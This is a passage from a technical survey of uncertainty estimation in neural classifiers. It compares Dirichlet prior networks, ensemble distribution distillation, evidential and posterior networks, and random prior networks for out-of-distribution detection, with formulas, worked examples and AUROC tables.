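Reverse KL is clearly better on two of the three CIFAR-10 tests. On the third, house numbers, the difference between the two losses is well within the variation between runs. The CIFAR-100 results are much more erratic, ranging from a perfect score on scenes to little better than chance on CIFAR-10, where an ensemble trained without outliers did far better. Malinin and Gales attribute this to the classifier's limited accuracy and the choice of outliers, not the loss. They may well be right, but that would mean a good loss is not enough to make the method dependable.

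### Moving outliers to the edges of the triangle

In theory, an ambiguous input keeps its full precision under reverse KL. Nandy and colleagues argue that the Dirichlet for such an input is still too flat, because the loss divides β among the overlapping classes. With β = 100 and three classes, this hardly matters, since even the target (34, 34, 34) has far lower mutual information than the flat Dirichlet. With 100 classes, however, an input that could equally belong to any class has the target (2, 2, …, 2). Its mutual information is 0.23, against 0.42 for the flat Dirichlet, so the two are much harder to tell apart.

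In practice, misclassified inputs also had lower precision, which the averaging argument does not predict. On CIFAR-10, precision alone separated the reverse-KL network's mistakes from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.887. This may be because difficult CIFAR-10 images resemble the CIFAR-100 outliers, so the network learns a compromise between the two targets.

For outliers, Nandy and colleagues aimed for Dirichlet concentrations well below 1 instead of a flat Dirichlet. Such concentrations put the density at the edges and corners of the triangle and give much higher mutual information than a flat Dirichlet does, which widens the gap in mutual information between outliers and ambiguous inputs.

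Simply lowering the outlier target in the reverse-KL loss to 0.1 per class did not work. On CIFAR-100, with TinyImageNet as the OOD test, the AUROC fell from 0.838 to 0.804. They therefore trained the average probabilities and the precision with separate terms:

L_in = −log p_y − (λ_in/K) Σ sigmoid(zₖ)

L_out = −(1/K) Σ log pₖ − (λ_out/K) Σ sigmoid(zₖ)

The first term of L_in is ordinary cross-entropy, and the first term of L_out is lowest when the probabilities are equal. The second terms control the precision through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which rises from 0 to 1 as the logit z increases. A positive λ_in rewards large logits on training images, and a negative λ_out rewards small ones on outliers. The concentration grows with the logit, from 0.007 at a logit of −5 to 148 at a logit of 5. Rewarding the precision directly would not work, because it has no upper limit and would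 soon outweigh the cross-entropy.

If both λs are zero, what remains is an ordinary softmax classifier that learns to give equal probabilities on outliers. Nandy and colleagues tested that too, which supplies the comparison missing from the 2018 experiments. The table gives AUROC, using maximum probability for the two softmax classifiers and mutual information for the Dirichlet networks:

| Trained on | OOD images | Plain softmax | Softmax with outliers | Reverse KL | New loss, λ_out > 0 | New loss, λ_out < 0 |
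|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 0.889 | 0.982 | 0.978 | 0.980 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.903 | 0.984 | 0.987 | 0.983 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 0.688 | 0.895 | 0.838 | 0.922 | 0.945 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scenes (LSUN) | 0.725 | 0.922 | 0.893 | 0.950 | 0.965 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 0.736 | 0.895 | 0.825 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| TinyImageNet | Textures | 0.709 | 0.958 | 0.912 | 0.984 | 0.987 |

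The softmax classifier trained with outliers roughly equals the reverse-KL network on CIFAR-10 and beats it on the two harder datasets. So in these tests, the outliers account for the reverse-KL network's advantage over a plain classifier, and its Dirichlet output adds nothing. The new loss beats the softmax classifier trained with outliers, by a wide margin on the harder datasets. But a positive λ_out, which still favours fairly flat Dirichlets on outliers, already gives most of that improvement. Training the precision separately seems to matter more than moving outliers to the edges.

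With the new loss, accuracy was about the same as a plain network's on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but fell from 62.5% to 59.4% on TinyImageNet. The new loss also makes it dangerous to follow the 2018 advice to detect OOD inputs with differential entropy, because differential entropy is very low for a Dirichlet with its density at the edges. With the negative λ_out, differential entropy had an AUROC of 0.06 on CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet.

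### Learning the spread from a real ensemble

All of these losses need someone to invent the target. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, took it from an ensemble instead. Ordinary distillation trains one network, the student, to reproduce an ensemble's average prediction, which discards the disagreement between members. In distribution distillation, the student outputs a Dirichlet that should make the individual predictions of all M members likely:

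L = −(1/M) Σ ln Dir(p⁽ᵐ⁾ | α(x))

Here p⁽ᵐ⁾ is the list of class probabilities from member m. Minimising this loss is equivalent to minimising a forward KL divergence, but it avoids the earlier fault. If every member returns nearly fifty-fifty for the scrawl, the targets cluster at fifty-fifty, and the Dirichlet that minimises the loss has a sharp peak there. Malinin and Gales had already noted that forward KL is sensible when such lists are available for each input.

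Early in training, the ensemble's predictions lie mostly in the corners of the triangle and the student's Dirichlet lies near the centre, so they barely overlap. Malinin and colleagues therefore divided the logits of both by a "temperature" to bring the two closer together, and gradually lowered it to 1. They found this essential on images.

Each ensemble used for distillation had 100 networks. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and TinyImageNet as the out-of-distribution data, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.817 using mutual information, and a single network's was 0.705 using entropy. Ordinary distillation gave 0.685, also with entropy, while distribution distillation gave 0.772 with mutual information. Adding CIFAR-10 images to the student's training data raised distribution distillation's score to 0.805. These extra images don't need to be labelled as outliers, since the ensemble's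 predictions are the training target for every image. A reverse-KL prior network that used the same images as outliers reached 0.727. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, though, the prior network scored 0.958 on TinyImageNet, higher than the ensemble's 0.914.

The distilled networks' confidence was also much closer to their accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the average gap between the two was 4.9 percentage points for the distilled network and 37.9 for the prior network. Malinin and colleagues suspect that the flat target on outliers contributed to the prior network's larger gap. The target on training images probably also contributes, because with 100 classes and β = 100 it gives the correct class an average probability of just over one half (101/200).

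A student network is trained to match the ensemble only on the inputs in its training set. On a synthetic dataset of three spirals, the student had patches of low mutual information far from the data until Malinin and colleagues added a ring of distant points to its training set. A Dirichlet may also be the wrong shape to fit the ensemble's predictions. On OOD images, these might form several clusters or a crescent, and a Dirichlet that covers them all is more spread out than the predictions are. The student did overestimate uncertainty on OOD images, although this did not seem to harm detection.

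Another reason the distillation loss fails is that, with very many classes, training goes mostly into matching tiny probabilities that hardly matter. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales, 2021) shows this in the loss's gradients, which determine how training changes each logit. If there are 1,000 classes, the student starts with a flat Dirichlet, and the ensemble gives one class 99.99%, the paper's formula gives a gradient of about 7.5 for the likely class and 8.6 for each of the 999 others. *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties* (2023) describes the same imbalance in models that generate sequences.

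Ryabinin and colleagues first summarised the ensemble as a single Dirichlet with the same average and a similar spread, then trained the student towards it with reverse KL. In the same example, the likely class then has a gradient about 1,600 times that of each other class. The older losses did not begin to converge on ImageNet's thousand classes, but the student trained with this one reached an accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 75.9% for a single network and 79.0% for the ensemble. The student reproduced the ensemble's spread less well. On ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen to be hard to detect as OOD, the ensemble's AUROC was 0.627 using a measure of disagreement related to mutual information, and the student's was 0.532. The student did better in translation. When an English-to-German system received sentences already in German, the student detected them with an AUROC of 0.709 using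 the same measure, but only 0.383 using entropy.

Prior networks can also predict quantities, such as the distance to an object in a photograph. Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues (2020), in *Regression Prior Networks*, replaced the Dirichlet with a Normal-Wishart distribution, a distribution over the mean and spread of a bell curve. Each input's target starts from a weak prior, based on the mean and variation of all the training values, and then counts the input's own value many times, or zero times for outliers. Reverse KL again combines conflicting values into one sensible target, and the network learns to return to the prior on outliers. An ensemble can supply the targets here too. Regression prior networks performed comparably to ensembles on standard regression datasets and two depth-estimation tasks.

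## Does a Dirichlet network's spread measure what it does not know?

Prior networks get their targets for unfamiliar inputs from outliers in the training data, or copy the spread of an ensemble. Two other types of Dirichlet network train only on labelled in-distribution data, without an ensemble, but their designers still expected the Dirichlet to flatten on unfamiliar inputs.

### Evidential deep learning

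Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax with a layer that outputs a non-negative number for each class, the evidence eₖ. The concentrations are

αₖ = eₖ + 1

With no evidence, every concentration is 1 and the Dirichlet is flat. The "belief" in class k is its evidence divided by the precision, eₖ/α₀, and the overall uncertainty is K/α₀, where K is the number of classes. Later papers call K/α₀ the vacuity. The beliefs and the vacuity add up to 1. With ten classes and 40 units of evidence, all for the first class, the concentrations are (41, 1, …, 1), the precision is 50, the belief in the first class is 0.8 and the vacuity is 0.2.

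The training loss for one image is

L = Σ (yₖ − αₖ/α₀)² + Σ αₖ(α₀ − αₖ) / (α₀²(α₀ + 1)) + λₜ KL(Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first term is the squared error of the average probabilities, and the second is their variance under the Dirichlet. The third penalises evidence for wrong classes: α̃ is the same as α, but with the correct class's concentration reset to 1. Its weight λₜ rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the data. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two losses based on logarithms, but found them less stable and too generous with evidence.

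The penalty is meant to teach the network to express uncertainty by shrinking the evidence to zero for training images that it can't classify correctly. But no term in the loss applies to inputs outside the training set. The penalty also ignores evidence for the correct class. With three classes, the loss is 0.055 for Dirichlet parameters (11, 1, 1) and 0.0009 for (101, 1, 1), where the first class is correct, so adding evidence for the correct class always lowers the loss. If a logit keeps rising as an input moves away from the data, as it can in a ReLU network, the evidence rises with it and the vacuity falls towards zero.

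The penalty also makes ambiguous inputs look unfamiliar. Suppose a scrawl is labelled 1 half the time and 2 the other half. Whichever label appears, the penalty applies to the evidence for the other. With the penalty at full weight, the loss is lowest at concentrations of about (1.25, 1.25, 1), which give a vacuity of 0.86. A network trained on thousands of these scrawls would therefore still give them a vacuity close to 1, the value for no evidence.

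Davies, Cerutti and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning*, found this confusion in trained networks, where the precision tracked how often the network misclassified each class. For some text classifiers, a simple model given only the precision could predict the class as accurately as the classifier itself. Davies and colleagues attribute the effect to the KL penalty. It was weak or absent in prior networks trained with outliers.

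Zero evidence also impedes training. Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, prove that when a network assigns a training image zero evidence for every class, the gradient is zero and the network learns nothing from that image. They report an accuracy of about 36% on CIFAR-100 for an evidential network with ReLU outputs, nearly 40 points below a softmax classifier. They add a term that rewards evidence for the correct class. This repairs the learning, but they don't claim that it makes the uncertainty more trustworthy.

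In the original tests, Sensoy and colleagues trained one network on MNIST digits and tested it on letters, and trained another on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on the other five. In both cases, the network's predictions for the unfamiliar images came much closer to maximum entropy than those of dropout, an ensemble and several Bayesian networks. However, the plots show entropy only for OOD images. A network that returned maximum entropy for every input would look perfect on them, so they can't replace an AUROC.

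### Posterior networks

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, tried to build the flatness into the architecture. An encoder network first reduces the input to a short list of features z. A separate density model for each class then estimates how common such features are in that class, and

α_c = 1 + N_c × P(z | c)

where N_c is the number of training examples of class c. For a class with 5,000 examples, a density of 0.02 gives 100 units of evidence, and a density of 0.0000001 gives 0.0005. The density models are normalizing flows, which bend a simple distribution such as a bell curve into a more complicated shape while keeping the total probability at 1.

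The key to the design is that the evidence for a class, added up over the whole feature space, can't exceed N_c. If the flow puts a lot of density where the training examples lie, little remains elsewhere, and the Dirichlet must become flat over most of the space. Prior networks and evidential networks don't limit the total evidence in this way.

However, the guarantee covers the feature space, and Charpentier and colleagues' argument for it assumes a fixed encoder. An encoder trained on cats and dogs may still place an airplane among the dogs, where the density is high. The encoder is also trained together with the flows, so it can change the amount of evidence. If the features of a class shrink to half their width in each of six dimensions, the density there rises 64-fold, and so does the evidence, even with no new training examples. A normalisation step after the encoder fixes the overall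 spread of the features but not how tightly each class clusters.

In the experiments, the prior networks used random noise as their outliers, because Charpentier and colleagues considered it unrealistic to have real ones. The figures below are AUPR with in-distribution inputs as positive, using the precision as the score for the Dirichlet networks and the variance of the predictions for dropout:

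| In-distribution data | OOD data | Dropout | Prior network (reverse KL) | Posterior network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.536 | 0.494 | 0.777 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers with pixel values 255 times too large | 0.537 | 0.248 | 0.993 |
| Nine classes of motor measurements | Two left-out classes | 0.406 | 0.381 | 0.887 |

The second row is the best support for the design, because any detector should notice inputs so far outside the normal range, and the prior network did worse than guessing. But this prior network was weak. It classified only 65% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, while Malinin and Gales had reached over 92% with the same loss and real images as outliers. The prior network trained on MNIST with clothing images as outliers detected clothing perfectly, but scored 0.78 on Japanese characters, compared with 0.95 for the posterior network.

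Removing the flow from the motor-data network cut the AUPR from 0.887 to 0.312, but accuracy also fell from 98% to 55%, so the drop in AUPR is not strong evidence for the density model. On house numbers, the maximum probability was a better score than the precision, which measures the Dirichlet's spread, with all four encoders that the paper compares (0.799 against 0.723 with the most accurate encoder). The density still affects both scores, because low evidence pulls the average probabilities towards equality.

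### What one label per input can reveal

Suppose someone draws a thousand coins from a bag, flips each once and gets 500 heads. The bag may contain only fair coins, or it may contain two-headed and two-tailed coins in equal numbers. One flip per coin can't distinguish the two bags, because it reveals only the average chance of heads. A training set usually has one label per image, so a network that has to learn a distribution over class probabilities has the same problem.

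Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman turned this into a theorem in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023). Assume that a true distribution over lists of probabilities exists, that nature draws a list from it and then a label from the list, and that a loss ℓ compares the network's distribution Q with the label. The expected loss is then

Σ m_y ℓ(Q, y)

where m is the average list. The true distribution enters only through m. Dir(1, 1) and Dir(100, 100) both average to (0.5, 0.5), so they give every possible Q the same expected loss. Whatever the loss, its minimum can't be at the flat Dirichlet in the first case and at the sharp one in the second. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, accept the result but point out that it covers only losses of this form. Distillation escapes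 it, because an ensemble supplies many lists for each input, which is like flipping each coin many times.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, asked what the right width would be. Their reference is the spread of predictions that would result from collecting a fresh training set of the same size again and again, and retraining each time. They then examined two ways of scoring a Dirichlet against a label, and proved three things:

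- An "inner" loss averages the lists first and scores the average. Its best distribution is not unique.
- An "outer" loss scores every list and averages the scores. Without a penalty, its best distribution is a single point with no spread at all.
- For any source of data, the outer loss has some penalty weight at which the learned distribution differs from the reference.

A two-class input with evenly divided labels shows the first two results. With a logarithmic score, the inner loss is ln 2, or 0.693, for both Dir(1, 1) and Dir(10, 10), so it doesn't distinguish between them. The outer loss is 1 for the flat Dirichlet and 0.719 for Dir(10, 10), and approaches 0.693 only as the precision goes to infinity. Without the penalty, minimizing the outer loss would therefore collapse the distribution to a point.

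The third result is weaker than it sounds, because it would hold even if only one unlucky weight failed.

### The width comes from the settings

Shen and colleagues calculated the width exactly. They considered the loss

L = average of −ln p_y + λ KL(Dir(α(x)) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

where the average is over the network's Dirichlet. Posterior networks use this loss, up to a constant. With λ = 1/β, it is also equivalent to the reverse-KL loss of prior networks without the outlier term. Several papers had derived their losses from different principles and arrived at the same place.

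If η(x) is the list of true class probabilities for an input, Shen and colleagues' theorem says that the ideal network outputs

α(x) = 1 + η(x)/λ

The precision is K + 1/λ for every in-distribution input. It doesn't depend on the number of training examples or on how common inputs like x are among them. The choice of λ, made before training, determines the spread.

Here are the ideal outputs of two three-class networks that learn from the same data with different settings. The clear image always has the label 1, and the ambiguous one has the labels 1 and 2 equally often:

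| | Clear image, λ = 0.1 | Clear image, λ = 0.01 | Ambiguous image, λ = 0.1 | Ambiguous image, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrations | (11, 1, 1) | (101, 1, 1) | (6, 6, 1) | (51, 51, 1) |
| Vacuity | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.03 |
| Mutual information | 0.065 | 0.008 | 0.069 | 0.009 |
| Estimated data uncertainty | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| True data uncertainty | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

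Mutual information is about eight times as high for the first network as for the second, and neither figure would change if the training set grew a thousandfold. But the uncertainty that mutual information is meant to measure should shrink as data accumulate, and *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* states that it vanishes in the limit of infinite data. The estimate of data uncertainty also depends on λ, although it is supposed to describe the world and not the network.

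Charpentier and colleagues set λ to 0.00001, which makes the ideal precision for a single CIFAR-10 image 100,010. That is more observations than CIFAR-10 has images. So the count N_c in their formula does not tie the evidence to the amount of data, because the encoder and the flows can make up whatever difference is needed to minimize the loss.

Shrinking λ as the training set grows would make the spread vanish at the intended rate, but a person would still have chosen that rate, and every familiar input would still get the same precision.

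The theorem describes an ideal network with unlimited data, so Shen and colleagues also trained real networks on datasets of different sizes. Accuracy rose with more data, but the average mutual information on test images hardly changed. In a second experiment, the estimated data uncertainty changed with λ, as the formula predicts.

An earlier paper by Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation* (2022), started this line of criticism. It holds that a faithful network's uncertainty should fall as the data grow and reach zero with infinite data. The paper's three theorems concern the loss of posterior networks. With λ = 0, the distribution is a single point from the start, so its uncertainty cannot fall. If λ is too large, the uncertainty never reaches zero. If λ is positive but too small, the uncertainty doesn't fall as it should.

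Shen and colleagues found an error in the proofs of the last two theorems, which take the differential entropy of a single point to be 0 when it is minus infinity. They conclude that the third theorem fails. The correction still strengthens the criticism as a whole, because the second theorem survives in a stronger form. Their formula leaves some spread at every positive λ, not just at large ones.

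### Can a meaningless number still be a good detector?

A detector only has to rank inputs. Changing λ from 0.1 to 0.01 changes every number in the table above, but the threshold can be adjusted to match. If unfamiliar inputs reliably got less evidence than familiar ones, vacuity would be an excellent OOD score even though its value had no meaning by itself. Shen and colleagues accept this and still recommend evidential methods as OOD detectors that need little compute.

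Shen and colleagues think the methods work for a simpler reason than the theory suggests. When the concentrations are exponentials of the logits, the precision is the sum of those exponentials. The negative logarithm of that sum is the "energy", which an existing type of detector uses with ordinary classifiers. Training that detector lowers the energy on in-distribution data and raises it on outliers, and Dirichlet training with outliers does nearly the same. To test whether the Dirichlet matters, they replaced the reverse-KL loss with the squared error between the logarithms of the network's concentrations and those of the target. On clusters of synthetic points, the two losses produced much the same uncertainty maps.

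The experiment on λ supports the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, with four OOD test sets, the average AUROC always improved as λ was reduced from 0.1 to 0.0001. A smaller λ demands a higher precision on familiar inputs, which may leave more room for unfamiliar inputs to fall below it. But an ever-higher precision makes no sense as an estimate of what the network does not know.

The ranking argument needs unfamiliar inputs to fall short, and without outliers nothing in the loss makes them do so. In synthetic tests by Shen and colleagues, a network with the plain loss and neither outliers nor a density model could not separate regions with data from regions without. This failure depends on how the particular network extrapolates. Ulmer and colleagues' evidential network for iris flowers did produce a nearly flat Dirichlet distribution at a point far from all three species.

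Outliers and density models both helped on the synthetic points, but neither had a clear advantage on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Shen and colleagues found that prior networks were sensitive to the choice of architecture, and that the density models could do badly even with a moderate number of features.

Their own remedy restores the uncertainty about the network's weights, which Malinin and Gales dropped. They trained 100 networks, each on a different random 80% of the training data, and distilled the predictions into one Dirichlet network. The disagreement among the 100 networks resembles Jürgens and colleagues' reference distribution. This method and ordinary ensemble distillation detected OOD images better than the label-trained networks did, especially on CIFAR-100, and the mutual information now fell as the training set grew. The method's drawback is that it requires training 100 networks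 first.

Distillation gives the spread a meaning on familiar inputs. For unfamiliar inputs, it relies on Shen and colleagues' stated assumption that the 100 networks agree on in-distribution data and disagree elsewhere.

### Reformulations from 2026

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, answer the criticism by changing what the number stands for. They treat the network's output as a Bayesian update, in which a prior gains some evidence:

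α(x) = e(x) + W × a

Here a is a list of prior class probabilities and W is the strength of the prior. The original method has W = K and equal probabilities, so each class starts with 1. They also show that at high precision, mutual information is approximately

(K − 1) / (2α₀)

For (34, 34, 34) this gives 0.0098, and the exact value is 0.0097. The vacuity therefore measures nearly the same thing as mutual information, which is distributional uncertainty. The method does not account for the separate uncertainty about the weights.

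Liu and colleagues concede that their uncertainty doesn't vanish with infinite data. Their reply has some merit for OOD detection, where a small constant spread on familiar inputs does no harm. But their loss weights the KL penalty by 1/τ, where τ is an adjustable "temperature". This weight plays the same role as λ, so the user still chooses the width. Making W adjustable adds a second choice. The paper cites a suggestion to set W to 2, which with ten classes would give each class a parameter of 0.2 when there is no evidence. That Dirichlet isn't flat, and its low differential entropy would be misread as confidence. The paper describes its OOD detection as comparable to that of other evidential methods.

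Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, changed more of the method itself. They derive the loss from variational inference, a technique for approximating a Bayesian posterior that can't be calculated directly. In practice, the squared-error and variance terms stay as they were, and the KL penalty now covers all classes, including the correct one:

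L = Σ (yₖ − αₖ/α₀)² + variance + β KL(Dir(α(x)) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

Evidence for the correct class can therefore no longer grow for free. They also replaced the last layer. Each class has a learned prototype vector, and the evidence depends on the angle between the prototype and the image's features:

eₖ = softplus(γ × (cosine of the angle − m))

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and γ and m are learned numbers. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, the evidence has an upper limit, however large the features get.

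Their comparison includes the original evidential network and Re-EDL, a variant from 2025 that simplifies the loss and makes the prior's weight adjustable. The AUROC figures are:

| Trained on | OOD images | Softmax | Ensemble of five | Original evidential network | Re-EDL | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.838 | 0.873 | 0.804 | 0.909 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | Flowers | 0.809 | 0.841 | 0.822 | 0.865 | 0.879 |
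| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.727 | 0.843 | 0.826 | 0.874 | 0.876 |
| Blood cells | Colon tissue | 0.451 | 0.440 | 0.313 | 0.573 | 0.720 |
| Blood cells | Kidney cells | 0.555 | 0.597 | 0.430 | 0.599 | 0.763 |
| Blood cells | Organ scans | 0.304 | 0.513 | 0.153 | 0.525 | 0.775 |

The original network's score of 0.153 on organ scans is the clearest sign in these papers that a Dirichlet network doesn't automatically produce flat distributions for unfamiliar inputs. Although it was trained only on blood cells, it ranked the organ scan as more familiar than the blood cell in 85% of pairs. Tang and colleagues suspect that medical images produce unusually large features, which an ordinary last layer turns into large amounts of evidence. The new layer prevents this, and the improvement on medical images is large.

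The evidence on CIFAR-10 is weaker. On CIFAR-100, the hardest of the three tests, the gain over Re-EDL is only 0.002, and FPR95 is worse (66% against 58%). The softmax classifier was only 83% accurate, compared with 94% for a plain network trained by Nandy and colleagues, so some of the competing methods could probably have performed better.

The medical results are also odd. On kidney cells, the new method has an AUROC of 0.763 but an FPR95 of 25%. If FPR95 is the share of OOD images accepted, these figures are consistent only if the accepted quarter of the kidney cells got, on average, more evidence than about four fifths of the blood cells. The new network still makes confident errors, though fewer than before.

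Does any of this answer the objection about width? Shen and colleagues' theorem holds for squared error as well as for logarithms. If the network could output any distribution at all, the loss would be lowest for a density proportional to

exp(−average of ‖y − p‖² / β)

where ‖y − p‖² is the squared distance between the label and a list p, and the average is over the labels. The size of the training set is missing here too. For an image with an undisputed label, β = 0.5 makes the density in the correct corner about 55 times that in a wrong corner, and β = 0.1 makes it about 485 million times. Tang and colleagues chose 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for blood cells, according to performance on validation data. That is a sensible way to tune a detector, but the resulting spread is no more a measurement of ignorance than before.

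They also offer a proof that starting each class at 1 is the best choice. The proof uses an upper limit on the network's loss on new data. This limit falls as the starting values get smaller, and they require those values to be at least 1, so the limit is lowest at 1. The proof does not address whether the uncertainty is faithful.

A more radical response is to stop using predictions to detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Position*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) argue that uncertainty about the label can't reliably show whether an input belongs to the training distribution, and that doing so requires a model of the inputs. Their evidence comes from ensembles, so it also challenges distillation. They tested an ensemble of five CIFAR-10 networks on a mixture of CIFAR-10 images and house numbers. The house numbers tended to have high entropy, but so did many ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and the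 disagreement between the networks was not systematically higher for the house numbers. Mutual information, which measures this disagreement, also can't exceed ln M for M networks (1.61 for five), so inputs that differ greatly in how unfamiliar they are can get similar scores.

Posterior networks already do this in part, since their evidence comes from a density model, but density models can fail too. Charpentier and colleagues modelled the density of a few learned features because density models of whole images had failed to tell CIFAR-10 from house numbers. Using learned features, however, brings back the problem of the encoder.

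## How can imitating a random network reveal an unfamiliar input?

The Dirichlet prior networks of Malinin and Gales need training outliers, and posterior networks need a density model. A random prior network needs neither, and it doesn't use class labels. It starts with a target network g, whose weights are random and never change. A second network, the predictor h, learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the training inputs. The score for a new input x is the squared error that remains, averaged over the M outputs:

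S(x) = ‖g(x) − h(x)‖² / M

The target's outputs have no meaning. For a photograph of a dog, they might be 0.3 and −1.2. But the same photograph always gives the same outputs, so the predictor can learn them from examples, and its predictions should be most accurate on inputs that resemble those examples.

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) used this error to make a program explore video games. The program earned a reward for reaching screens where the error was high, since these were probably new. With no other reward, it consistently found more than half the rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which earlier programs often failed to score at all. In a simpler test, Burda and colleagues trained predictors on images of the digit 0 mixed with varying numbers of images of one other digit. The more images of the other digit a predictor had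 seen, the lower its error on new images of that digit.

Burda and colleagues attribute prediction error to too few similar training examples, randomness in the quantity being predicted, a predictor that is too simple, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only a shortage of similar examples indicates that an input is unfamiliar. A fixed random network always gives the same output for the same input, and a predictor with the same architecture can in principle match it, so the only other possible cause is imperfect training. A scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7 should therefore produce a low error if the training set contains many like it, even if their labels conflict. Dirichlet networks have trouble learning from labels to distinguish such ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones.

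### From one error to an estimate of variance

Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues, in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (2020), turned the error into an estimate of variance. They draw B random targets and train a separate predictor for each. If eᵢ is the squared error of pair i on a new input, averaged over the M outputs, then

mean(x) = (1/B) Σ eᵢ

spread(x) = √((1/B) Σ (eᵢ − mean(x))²)

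S(x) = max(0, mean(x) + β × spread(x) − σ²)

The constant β adds a safety margin, because a few targets may give a low error by luck. Subtracting the noise variance σ² leaves only uncertainty about the function. A separate network, trained in the usual way, makes the actual predictions.

Suppose the inputs are single numbers and the training points are 1, 2 and 4. To keep the arithmetic simple, the targets here are random walks instead of networks. Each walk starts at 0 and moves by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and variance 1 per unit of x. The best predictor joins the known values with straight lines and stays flat after the last one. Here are four made-up targets:

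| Target at 2 | Target at 4 | Target at 3 | Predictor at 3 | Squared error at 3 | Target at 8 | Predictor at 8 | Squared error at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.64 | 2.9 | 0.8 | 4.41 |
| −1.1 | −1.9 | −0.9 | −1.5 | 0.36 | −4.6 | −1.9 | 7.29 |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.25 |
| 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 3.61 |

The mean error is 0.46 at x = 3, between two training points, and 3.89 at x = 8, far outside them. With unlimited targets, these means would be 0.5 and 4. With β = 1 and no noise, the score is zero at the training points, 0.76 at x = 3 and 6.40 at x = 8. The third target alone would have been misleading, because its error happens to be lower at x = 8 than at x = 3.

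### The estimate is not too low, on average

Ciosek and colleagues compare their estimate with a hypothetical Bayesian method. This method knows the distribution from which the targets come and sees one target's values at the training points. It then works out the mean m(x) and variance V(x) of the values that the target could still take at x. No predictor with the same information can have a lower average squared error than m(x), so for each output

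average of (g(x) − h(x))² = V(x) + average of (h(x) − m(x))² ≥ V(x)

In the random-walk example, V(3) is 0.5. A predictor that copies the value at the nearest training point to the left would have an average error of 1 at x = 3. Poor training therefore raises the uncertainty estimate, which is safer than lowering it.

The inequality holds for the average over all possible targets. Four targets gave 0.46 in the example, slightly below V(3). If v is the standard deviation of mean(x), a standard inequality (Chebyshev's) gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

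mean(x) + v/√δ ≥ V(x)

The term β × spread(x) provides a margin of this kind, although with few targets the spread is itself only a rough estimate.

The guarantee depends on the prior, because the Bayesian method assumes that the true function comes from the same distribution as the random targets. Suppose every target is a straight line through zero, g(x) = wx. One training point at x = 1 determines w, so V(1,000) and the predictor's error there are both zero. The guarantee holds, but the detector doesn't flag x = 1,000 as unfamiliar, even though it is far from the training point. A deep network has far more weights, but their number is still finite, and enough training data could in principle determine them.

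Burda and colleagues raise an objection to their own method. A predictor that copies the target perfectly on every input exists, since the target itself is one. They reply that ordinary training did not find such a predictor in their digit test. The inequality also implies that no training method can find one reliably while the data leave real doubt about the target. But a detector needs this doubt to be greatest on OOD inputs, and the inequality doesn't guarantee that.

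### The estimate shrinks as data grow

The other guarantee is that the estimate converges to zero with more data:

S(x) → 0 as the number of training points N → ∞

The number of targets B must also grow. In the random-walk example, the average error midway between two training points a distance d apart is d/4, so it falls from 0.5 to 0.025 as the gap narrows from 2 to 0.1. Shen and colleagues found that Dirichlet networks trained on labels lack this property, because their spread depends on a setting.

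The theorem covers new inputs from the same source as the training data. At x = 8, the average error stays at 4 however many training points lie between 0 and 4. A detector should behave this way, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that deep networks will.

The proof also assumes that the predictor keeps fitting its targets down to the noise level as the dataset grows, that its outputs are bounded, and that they can't change faster than some fixed rate as the input changes. Real training may stop before reaching the noise level, and ordinary training sets no fixed limit on how fast a network's outputs can change.

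On typical computer-vision tasks, Ciosek and colleagues report that random priors outperformed deep ensembles at both OOD detection and calibration. (Calibration is the match between stated uncertainty and actual errors.)

### Why the error resembles disagreement in an ensemble

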